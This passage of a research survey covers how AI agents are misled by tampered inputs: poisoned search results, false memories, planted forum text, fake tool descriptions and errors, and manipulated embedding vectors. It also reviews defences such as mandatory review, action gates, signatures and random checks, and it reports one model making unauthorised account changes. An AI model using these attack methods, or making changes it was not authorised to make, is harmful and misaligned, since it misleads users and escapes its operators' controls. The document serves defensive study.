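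Filters that look for commands miss these attacks, and false text doesn't reliably look different from true text. Schlichtkrull cites evidence that even human experts do no better than chance at detecting deceptive intent from the surface of a message.

*Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder altered facts are to detect than added instructions. Its detector looks for suspicious phrases, odd formatting and contradictions within and between documents. On general-knowledge questions, it caught all 15 cases with an instruction added to the source document, eight of 15 with an added contradiction, three of 15 with misleading qualifiers, and none of 15 with a swapped name or number.

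These samples are small, and a case counts as a miss even when the search never returned the altered document. The detector did better with swapped values in a set of 40 rules for secure programming, where an altered value could conflict with other rules. It caught 7 of 12 cases but also raised 17 false alarms in 68 clean ones.

Schlichtkrull gave models 60 invented cases in which a search had returned a misleading document, and they had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. Nineteen models from 2025 or earlier included it 88% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4 included it least often, at 61.7%. In cases involving fake charities, the models included the document almost every time.

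Schlichtkrull proposes automated fact-checking as a defence. The agent would choose which claims to check, search for evidence, examine the source's record, decide what to believe and explain the decision to the user. To estimate the benefit, Schlichtkrull gave the models a sentence refuting the document, a warning about its source, or both. The share of documents they included fell to 39% with the refutation, 15% with the warning and 5% with both.

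The test gave the models this evidence, so it didn't measure whether they would decide to look for it. The proposal's first step is to choose which claims are worth checking, so an attacker could try to prevent a check by making a false claim look unimportant. All 60 documents were misleading, so the results also don't show how often a refutation or warning would lead a model to reject a good document. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that the best fact-checking systems judged only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly, and that attackers can plant false evidence for them to find.

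### False statements in an agent's memory

An agent with long-term memory can store a false statement once and retrieve it in many later sessions. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this with Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops.

The test used 120 questions about long chat histories. For each question, a model wrote three short, ordinary-sounding exchanges that stated the same wrong answer. These 360 false memories were about 1.2% of the total but reduced accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%.

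Aegis screens memories before storing them. In its strongest configuration, it caught 83.2% of hidden instructions in a standard test and flagged only 3.5% of harmless texts containing words typical of such attacks. However, it stopped none of 360 false memories. To recognise a false memory, the screening software would need to have the true answer, and then the agent would not need the memory.

The agent usually received the true memory as well, so its context often contained a contradiction. In a variant of the test that recorded which memories the search returned, the true memory was among them for 99% of questions, yet accuracy was only 32%. A false memory ranked first in the search results for every question, and the agent had instructions to answer only from its memories, so it could not consult another source.

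Aegis also gives a lower score to memories from untrusted channels, such as web pages. At the default setting, this penalty made no detectable difference. It could offset an advantage of up to 0.175 in similarity to the question, but the false memories echoed the questions' wording and had an advantage of 0.32.

A stronger penalty raised accuracy to 47.5%, but did so by excluding everything from untrusted channels. When Karunanidhi labelled the genuine evidence as untrusted and added no false memories, the same penalty cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%.

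### Claims the agent cannot test

An attacker doesn't have to disguise a false claim if the agent has no easy way to test it. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied agents that use published write-ups to look for security flaws in software. They planted write-ups containing false technical claims and recorded whether an agent's plan came to depend on those claims.

Park and colleagues explain the results with what they call the verification boundary, which sorts claims by the evidence an agent could use to refute them:

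- **Code-verifiable:** The files the agent already has can settle the claim. Agents rejected nearly all false claims of this kind.
- **Knowledge-verifiable:** The files can't settle the claim, but the model may know enough to judge it. Newer models rejected some false claims that older ones accepted.
- **Runtime-dependent:** The claim concerns how other software behaves when it runs, and neither the files nor the model's knowledge can settle it. Agents accepted nearly all false claims of this kind.

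The pattern also appeared with 11 real security flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three well-known flaws but accepted all seven runtime-dependent claims about flaws that became public after its training data ended. An earlier model accepted the remaining claim, but Opus 4.6 rejected it based on its knowledge of how the software worked.

Agents could in principle test a runtime-dependent claim by finding the exact version of the software or by running it, but none tried. In terms of the cost rule, rereading the files has almost no chance of exposing the fault, and the checks that could expose it take more effort.

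The match between claim type and acceptance is partly built in, because Park and colleagues assigned the types for the real flaws partly based on whether agents had accepted the claims. They also withheld correct write-ups in some tests, and agents accepted fewer false claims when correct write-ups were available.

Whether an agent accepts a claim can also depend on the set-up. The agent accepted one claim when it received the write-up directly, but rejected the same claim in a full run after finding code that contradicted it. Telling the agents to separate verifiable claims from unverified ones reduced acceptance from 100% to about zero in five runtime-dependent cases. So when told to consider whether a claim was verified, the agents could recognise that it wasn't and rely on the source code instead.

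### A single false search result

In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built small artificial versions of the web, with thousands of articles about invented events. They removed questions that a strong model could answer without searching. In the attack condition, the first search returned an article with detailed false claims as its top result. Agents could run unlimited further searches, and articles with the correct information were available.

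GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% with the false article, and o3's fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. People who tried a small sample of the questions scored 98% without the article and 93% with it, so careful readers could still find the answers.

The false article doesn't seem to have made the agents suspicious. We would expect suspicious agents to search more, but GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls with the article and 6.45 without it. The models also remained highly confident in their answers. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their prompt gave no advice about judging sources.

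*Poisoning the Well*, a post on Salesforce's research blog, reports that agents searched less after a false document appeared in their search results. It tested agents using two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on difficult questions that normally take several searches. With a planted document supporting a wrong answer, the agents gave that answer about 80% of the time and reported more confidence.

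Salesforce suggests that the document switched the agents from looking for an answer to confirming one. Agents often returned the false answer even when they couldn't find support for it. This is the most direct evidence here that false material can make agents stop searching early.

However, the gpt-oss-120b agent answered only 21.9% of the questions correctly without the false documents, so it would often have kept searching without finding the answer. A true document that answered the question might have shortened the search just as much, but the experiment did not test this.

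In contrast, Yang and colleagues found that agents often made more tool calls when results were false. Salesforce's false documents satisfied every condition in the question, while many of Yang and colleagues' false results were the wrong kind of answer or had an impossible sign. This may explain the difference, because an agent that stops once it has an answer would stop sooner with documents like Salesforce's. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

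### Poisoned documents in research tasks

Research agents read many sources and write a long report, which should give them more chances to catch a false claim. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* on 100 research tasks, using two open-source systems with three models each. They wrote documents that supported a specific false conclusion and added them to the search results. They counted a failure only when the final report endorsed the conclusion.

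No report did so without the added documents, but 54.7% did with one. Adding more made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three.

Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search tools all judged it misleading when asked directly. Three of those models also ran the research agents, so they could find the fault when told to check. This suggests that the research task often failed to trigger an effective check.

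Agents adopted the false conclusion far more often when the documents arrived just before they wrote the report (85.5% of reports) than when the documents arrived before the research began (40.5%) or partway through (44.2%). Agents that continue researching after reading a document may find contrary evidence, even if they never set out to check it. But an attacker who posts a page on the web would rarely control when an agent reads it.

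Moving the documents up or down the search results changed the rate by less than two percentage points on average. Shah and Ozgur suggest that agents rely too heavily on the top result, but they tested only that position. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that, at least in a research task, a false document can do nearly as much harm further down the list as at the top.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) come closer to partial tampering in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They simulated short additions to genuine pages that anyone can edit or comment on, such as forum threads, with each addition recommending an invented product or business. They changed only what the agents received and left the real pages intact.

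In the main test, about 13 words added to one page reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the research system. Of the reports from those runs, 38% to 51% mentioned the invented name. Large amounts of genuine text did not reliably protect the agents. When they received whole forum threads, the added words made up at most 4% of the text, but 30% to 53% of the reports still mentioned the name.

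Cryptocurrency was harder to attack than roadside assistance. At most 30% of the reports exposed to the added text mentioned the invented cryptocurrency, compared with at least two-thirds for the invented service when agents looked for an alternative to a roadside assistance service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models are more sceptical of an unknown currency. Questions about weight-loss supplements were also hard to attack, because the searches rarely returned the same user-written page twice.

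The agents in these tests ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model. Zhang and colleagues could not attack commercial research systems without altering the live web, but they could see which sources those systems cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. This attack has fewer chances to work on a system that rarely uses such pages, although systems can also read pages they don't cite.

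### Authority and citations

Signs of authority can make a false document more persuasive. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the documents came from a high-authority institution and 46.2% when they came from a low-authority one. Style had a larger effect, with rates of 61.0% for documents written like research papers and 37.5% for those written like social media posts.

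Gemini Deep Research reacted more strongly to authority, with rates of 54% for high-authority sources and 8% for low-authority ones. But Yang and colleagues found that labels naming a source had little effect. Unlike adding a label, rewriting a document as a paper changes the text and may add detail and apparent evidence, so authority may not fully explain the effect of style.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) studied pressure from users instead of documents. Seven models answered questions, and a simulated user then disagreed, rightly in some conversations and wrongly in others. Here, sensitivity (d′) is how much more readily a model gives in to a user who is right than to one who is wrong, and the criterion (c) is how reluctant it is to give in to either.

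GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro had the highest sensitivity, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 and a criterion near zero or above. A model with a d′ of 1.6 and a criterion of zero would accept 79% of correct challenges and 21% of wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models had a d′ below 0.9 and a negative criterion, so they gave in easily whether or not the user was right. Llama 3.3 70B gave in during at least 96% of conversations under pressure, so its scores mean little.

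Five of the seven models gave in more readily when a challenge included a citation they could not look up than when it simply disagreed. Their criterion fell by between 0.23 (GPT-6 Luna) and 0.93 (DeepSeek). In the example above, a fall of 0.23 would raise acceptance of wrong challenges from 21% to 28%.

Citations also reduced d′ in DeepSeek and the three Ministral models. The cited textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones should have found the two cases easier to tell apart. More forceful wording had little effect on most models, but it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give in.

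The models did much better when a rule determined what they should do. In a second test, they acted as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only if the system reported that it had verified the user. Five of the seven, including models that readily gave up correct answers, never made an unauthorised change in 960 conversations each. Ministral 3B, one of the other two, made the change in 36% of unverified conversations where the user claimed authority. With this rule, the agents did not need to judge whether the user sounded trustworthy, but the test covered only one kind of request.

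Citations can also discourage people from checking an agent's work. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses the term "citation laundering" for reports that cite a poisoned source and so appear to endorse it. A reader may not open a properly formatted reference, and one who does will find that the source supports the claim.

### What the attacks require

These attacks need different kinds of access, and most of the experiments made the attacker's job easier in some way.

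| Experiment | What an attacker would need | How the experiment helped |
|---|---|---|
| Karunanidhi | A way to get text into the agent's memory, and a good guess at later questions | A model wrote the false memories from the actual questions and answers |
| Park and colleagues | The ability to publish where the agent looks for write-ups | Some tests withheld correct write-ups |
| Shah and Ozgur | Control of the top search result | The researchers placed the article there |
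| Salesforce | A page that matches the question well | In the first test, the researchers inserted the page into the results |
| Zhu and colleagues | A page that the agent's search returns | The researchers added the documents to the results |
| Zhang and colleagues | An ordinary account on a public site | The researchers chose target pages from the agents' own searches |
| Basta and colleagues | A conversation with the agent | The agent could not look up the cited source |

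Getting the false material in front of the agent can be the hardest part. When Salesforce's documents had to compete with more than 100,000 clean ones, the attack's success rate against gpt-oss-120b fell from about 80% to 22.9%. *FORGE* (2026), another study of attacks on research agents, assumes an attacker who cannot see the model, its instructions or the user's question. The attacker's web pages must outrank genuine ones for the agent to read them.

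None of the attacks in the table came from an attacker who watched an agent's response and tried again. Zhu and colleagues revised their documents to make sure the claims were false, not to make them more persuasive. Park and colleagues describe how an attacker might adapt to defences but did not test such an attack. Karunanidhi began a test with an adaptive attacker but did not finish it in time.

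The success rates could therefore be too low for an attacker who can practise on the same agent, and too high for one who struggles to get a page into the search results. Salesforce's two tests give some idea of how much getting into the results matters, but these experiments don't measure the effect of practice.

Some people are already trying such attacks. After an early version of Zhang and colleagues' paper became public, several online communities reported being targeted by posts meant to influence AI-generated answers. One, a forum about medical supplements, changed its moderation practices. Zhang and colleagues then simulated the attack on 460 questions adapted from related forums. When they added content to a single page, the agent recommended a nonexistent supplement in about 10% of its reports.

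## What works when suspicion cannot be relied on?

If an attacker can remove the cues that make an agent suspicious, a defence needs another trigger. Instructions and reliability labels helped little in earlier experiments, and the monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built usually did not run when data was truncated, because there was no error to trigger it. The software around an agent can instead run a check every time, at random, or whenever the agent is about to change something. These checks don't need a cue, but they can expose a false input only by comparing it with something the attacker has not changed.

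### Optional and mandatory checks

Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi compared checks that an agent may choose with one that it can't skip. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked through 31 mathematics problems under four policies:

- **No check:** The agent used its tools and submitted an answer.
- **Mandatory review:** The software held back the first answer and told the agent to check its reasoning, tool use and result before submitting again.
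- **Optional reviewer:** The agent could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result. The reviewer saw the problem and the result but not the agent's reasoning.
- **Optional test:** The agent could test a result with a different operation, such as putting a root back into its equation.

The table shows how often the final answers were right, with correct tool returns and with one corrupted return.

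| Policy | Haiku, correct returns | Haiku, corrupted return | Sonnet, correct returns | Sonnet, corrupted return | False distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 72.4% | 100% | 81.5% | Not applicable |
| Mandatory review | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Optional reviewer | 96.7% | 79.3% | 100% | 80.0% | 0% |
| Optional test | 96.6% | 79.3% | 100% | 84.6% | 0% |

Mandatory review removed the whole loss, while the optional checks removed little of it. The gain from mandatory review is statistically clear for Haiku but could be due to chance for Sonnet, which had less room to improve.

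The policies differed mainly in how often agents checked: in 90.9% of runs with mandatory review, 68.5% with the optional reviewer and 74.5% with the optional test. When agents checked, they were right at least 95% of the time under all three policies. But they may have chosen to check when the error was easy to see, so the optional checks might not work as well if agents always used them.

Perfect recovery also depended on any later tool call returning a correct result. In the 55 runs with a corrupted return under mandatory review, agents made a different call in 39, repeated the same call in 11 and made no further call in five. The problems were also easy enough to solve without a tool. By contrast, an agent told to review its total for version (c) of the revenue report would add up the same 1,191 rows and confirm it.

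### Comparing two returns

Software can also compare search results before the agent sees them. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested a re-query verifier on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. For each search, the software obtained two results independently. If at least half of the distinct words in the two results appeared in both, it accepted the result. Otherwise, it told the agent that the search had found nothing.

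With 70% of results corrupted, the verifier raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score by 5.9 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.8. (F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, out of 100.) The verifier accepted no false results in the Qwen runs, where the researchers counted them, so Llama's drop did not come from letting false results through.

The likelier reason is that it left the agent with almost nothing to read. It accepted only 106 of Qwen's 1,279 results (8%), close to the 9% (30% × 30%) we would expect if it accepted a result only when both draws were genuine. It therefore seems to have rejected about 70% of the genuine results and all the corrupted ones.

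The agent then had to rely on its own knowledge. Without search results, Qwen scored 22.3 and Llama 2.9. The same pattern appeared within Qwen's results. The verifier raised Qwen's success rate by 50 percentage points on the 60 questions Qwen could answer without searching and lowered it by about five points on the other 240, though that drop could be due to chance.

This method works when errors vary from one draw to the next. If someone has edited a stored file, both draws contain the same false text and agree, so the verifier would accept version (c) every time.

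### Checks before and after an action

A gate is a small program that inspects an action before the agent carries it out. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four gates in a simulated airline's customer service. The booking tools carried out any well-formed request, even one the airline's rules forbade. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error.

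One of the four gates blocked a cancellation unless the database showed the booking was eligible. The others covered baggage, passenger numbers and changes to records the agent had not read. With all four gates, GPT-4o mini completed 42.0% of tasks, up from 29.6%, and a larger repeat of the test found almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's completion rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a smaller test that nobody has repeated.

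These gates don't depend on whether the agent believes what it has read. In one task, a user gave false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents handled it correctly in all 16 runs with gates and in at most one of 16 without them.

A gate can still be wrong. All 161 refusals by the cancellation gate were correct, but 40 of the 42 by the baggage gate blocked a valid change. Even a correct refusal doesn't finish the task, and in one case the gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts. Gates also depend on the database being accurate, so an attacker who altered a ticket's fare class there could get a forbidden cancellation approved.

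*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested simpler checks on agents' terminal commands. A program that looked for bad syntax, missing software and unsupported options caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. The first two checks alone caught half of the invalid commands and raised no false alarms.

Althoubi also tested how agents specify changes to code. Edits that gave line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of files when the file had since shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace either worked or failed with an error. An agent can therefore check a file without an extra step by quoting the text it expects to find. Althoubi assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the checks, and the checks don't assess whether the intended change is a good one.

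Software can also check after an action whether it had the intended effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes read-only checks that do this. They can return "unknown" as well as true or false, because a database may take a while to show a change. A check that covers only part of the effect can mistake partial success for full success.

### Testing actions against the user's request

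Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, designed a defence against attackers who control some of an agent's tools. Such an attacker can write a false rule into a tool's description or return a fake error that directs the agent to a harmful tool. VIGIL works in steps:

1. Before the agent reads any tool descriptions, a model turns the user's request into limits. For a travel booking, for example, payments may go only to merchants.
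2. Another step rewrites tool descriptions and messages to remove commands while keeping the factual content.
3. The agent proposes several possible courses of action without carrying them out.
4. A model rejects any that break the limits or don't serve the request. The agent then carries out one that passes, or looks for another.

Compared with undefended agents, VIGIL cut the success rate of attacks through tools from 73.8% to 8.1% for Qwen3-max and from 58.9% to 12.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, far more for Gemini (65.3% to 40.8%) than for Qwen (79.6% to 74.5%).

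VIGIL did worst against tools whose descriptions advertised attractive features, such as a file reader that also adds up figures. These attacks succeeded in 24.0% of cases with Qwen and 38.0% with Gemini. They resemble attacks by content, because the description makes a claim rather than giving an order. VIGIL tests whether an action fits the user's request, not whether the data is true. The user asked for a sales report to be read and totalled, so version (c) would pass.

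### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. Suppose the company records the hash of its complete revenue report, and the agent's software recalculates the hash before each use. If somebody then deletes nine rows, the two hashes won't match, even if the total looks ordinary. This turns the silent fault of version (c) into an open error, which agents handle much better.

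An attacker who could replace the recorded hash would defeat this check, unless the hash is digitally signed. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for the altered report.

A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true. If an employee deletes the nine rows before the company signs the report, the false version will carry a valid signature.

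In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested this distinction with signed document packs for offline devices. Layered checks, including signatures, hashes and version numbers, rejected all 12 attacks that broke the rules for signing and updating a pack. But in their earlier work, a poisoned pack with a valid signature passed every check.

They also tried to detect changed facts in updates by using a language model to look for contradictions with the existing text. This screen scored 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, because the model treated a near-copy with one changed fact as agreeing with the original. Checking for near-copies instead scored 0.998, but rewording the whole passage defeats that check.

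A signature can also cover parts that don't match each other. The packs contained text and vectors, which are lists of numbers that a search program uses to find relevant passages. An attacker inside the publisher could leave the text ordinary and choose vectors that brought up the wrong passage. Software can catch this by recalculating the vectors, but only if it requires a close match. When the tolerance was wide enough to allow for a low-precision model's rounding errors, an attack that planted a misleading note reduced correct answers from 75% to 39%.

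### Weighing advice separately

Another approach is to keep possibly false material away from the part of the system that makes decisions. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this for advice from another agent. In 24 tasks, six models had to find a safe download among real malicious websites, choose among online listings that included a scam, or pick the one of four code changes that fixed a security flaw. An adviser based on GPT-5 knew the right choice and tried either to help or to mislead them.

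Without advice, each model completed between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. Bad advice lowered the completion rate by 40.6 percentage points and good advice raised it by 19.9. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate advised actions from −1 to 1, the models rated bad advice −0.47 on average and good advice 0.54. As in the group-chat experiment, the models could recognise a fault but often didn't act on it.

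The researchers' vigilance harness makes three separate model calls for each decision. The first extracts the action the adviser recommends. The second rates that action without seeing the advice, giving a value v. The third chooses an action as if there were no adviser.

The harness also keeps an estimate of the adviser's usefulness, λ, which starts at 0.5. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood of that rating if the adviser is helpful and (1 − v)/2 as the likelihood if the adviser is malicious. Bayes' rule then gives

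P = (1 + v)λ / [(1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ)],

and λ moves part of the way towards P:

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (P − λ).

When the two actions differ, the harness follows the adviser only if λ is higher than τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone. For example, a first rating of −0.6 gives P = 0.2 and lowers λ to 0.41, while a first rating of 0.8 gives P = 0.9 and raises λ to 0.66. If τ is 0.7, the harness uses the agent's own action in both cases.

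The harness recovered 36.4 of the 40.6 points lost to bad advice, while just warning the models that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18.1. But when the advice was good, the harness lowered performance by 17.2 points, about as much as the warning did (15.6).

Agents with the harness therefore scored about four points lower than they did without advice when the advice was bad, and three points higher when it was good. Much of the protection seems to come from ignoring the adviser. By these averages, the harness beats both following all advice and ignoring all of it only if between about 32% and 39% of the advice is bad. This range is rough because there were so few tasks. The method also works only for tasks that the agent can do alone, so it can't help an agent total sales that it can't see.

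### Random checks

An attacker who studies an agent may learn what makes it suspicious, but can't predict which inputs a random draw will select. The theory of random checks comes from inspection games, in which an inspector verifies that another party keeps to the rules (Avenhaus, *Applications of Inspection Games*, 2004). The field began with arms control in the 1960s and now also covers auditing and environmental monitoring (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002).

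Suppose an attacker gains g from undetected tampering and pays a penalty F if caught. Software checks a random share q of inputs, and each check finds tampering with probability d. The attacker's expected payoff is

(1 − qd) × g − qd × F = g − qd × (g + F).

This is zero, so the attacker has nothing to gain or lose by tampering, when

q = g / (d × (g + F)).

The table gives this checking rate for a gain of $100 and a detection chance of 0.8.

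| Penalty if caught | Checking rate needed |
|---|---|
| $300 | 31% |
| $100 | 63% |
| $25 | 100% |
| None | 125% |

At any checking rate above the one shown, an attacker who tampers should expect to lose money. With no penalty, the required rate exceeds 100%, so even checking every input would leave the attacker an expected gain of $20. Random checks could deter an employee who might lose a job, but probably not an anonymous stranger who can post another web page. Detection matters just as much as the penalty, because if d halves to 0.4, the required rate for a $300 penalty doubles to 63%. If the check only reopens an edited file, no rate is high enough.

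A deterrent can also undermine itself. If nobody tampers, the checks find nothing and the company has a reason to stop paying for them, which makes tampering attractive again. With the earlier figures of $5 for a check and $500 for an undetected error, checking saves money only if more than 1.25% of reports are wrong. In equilibrium, the company checks 31% of reports and attackers tamper with 1.25%, and neither side would gain by changing its rate.

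A larger penalty would lower the first figure but not the second, which depends only on the company's own costs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) notes that this result is known as the "paradox of penalties". The company can escape it by committing in advance to a checking rate slightly above 31% and keeping to it even when the checks find nothing. Software can do this easily, because boredom doesn't make it check less often.

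Without deterrence, random checks only limit losses. If 20 of 1,000 reports are wrong, checking 31% of the reports costs about $1,560, catches about five of the wrong ones, and saves $2,500. Checking all 1,000 costs $5,000 and saves $8,000, so the company should check them all if it can afford to.

Random checks also help the company estimate how common tampering is, because a random sample includes ordinary-looking reports. If each check catches 80% of faults, finding five in about 313 checks gives a correct estimate of 2%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* includes hidden random reviews of unflagged work for a similar reason.

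All this assumes an attacker who knows the checking rate and weighs gains against losses. No published study seems to have tested random input checks in AI agents facing such an attacker.

### The cost of checking, and of checking less

The defences that need the least computation don't call a model. Althoubi's command checks typically took about 2.5 milliseconds. Mandatory review adds another round of model work to every task, and the vigilance harness needs three model calls for each decision. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, recalculating eight vectors a second slowed the language model by 23% to 31%. Distrusting sound inputs adds to the overhead.

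These drawbacks give developers a reason to remove checks that seem useless. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that when models reasoned at length about mathematics problems, 85% to 95% of their rechecks only confirmed an earlier result.

Their method suppresses such rechecks without retraining the model. A small program detects a sentence that begins a recheck and finds the 30 most similar rechecks in a store of about 10,000 past ones. If more than 80% of those 30 changed nothing, the program inserts a sentence saying the result needs no further checking, and the model usually moves on.

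This shortened the models' reasoning by 8% to 9% on average and by at most 16.8%, while average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The reduction of up to 20.3% given in the paper's abstract matches a version that suppressed every recheck it detected, and that version lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

These tests could not reveal a loss of protection against tampering, because they used five sets of mathematics problems with no tools and no false inputs. A model could stop checking its inputs and get the same score. The method targets rechecks of a model's own reasoning, and its effect on input checks is unknown. But the two kinds of check can overlap, since agents in the optional-reviewer runs mostly checked tool returns by recalculating or trying another method.

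Counting how often a check changes something is also the wrong test when errors are costly. If 2% of reports are wrong and a check catches 80% of them, 98.4% of checks will find nothing. A rule with an 80% threshold would suppress these checks, although each costs $5 and saves $8 on average. Tampering makes this worse, because a carefully tampered report resembles the clean ones in the store.

A fair test would run the same agents with and without suppression, on both intact and tampered inputs. It would give them a source that could expose the tampering, and measure the adoption rate and false distrust as well as the length of their reasoning.

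### Which defence suits which tampering?

| Kind of tampering | Suitable defence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes a file after its publisher has signed it | A hash or signature that software verifies before every use | Anything false when the publisher signed it |
| Someone removes or alters rows before signing | A comparison with a separate record, for every file or a random sample | Changes that the attacker made in both places |
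| A tool returns a false value once | A repeated call or mandatory review | A false value that stays the same |
| A false claim is meant to justify a forbidden action | A gate that reads the database | False entries in the database |
| A tool description or error message gives harmful orders | A test of each action against the user's request, as in VIGIL | False data that the user asked for |
| Another agent gives bad advice on a task the agent can do alone | A separate judgement of the task, as in the vigilance harness | Much of the benefit of good advice |

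False web pages don't fit the table well. The people who write them may face no penalty, and nobody has a trusted original to compare them with. The remaining defenses are independent sources and the fact-checking that Schlichtkrull proposes, which is still unreliable.

A company has better options for its own files. For the revenue report, software could verify the signature and compare the row count with the sales database every time, since both checks take almost no time or computing power. For a random sample of reports, it could also compare every row with the database, which would catch altered amounts that leave the row count unchanged. If someone had deleted the nine orders from the database as well, the company would need a record that this person could not edit, such as its bank statements.
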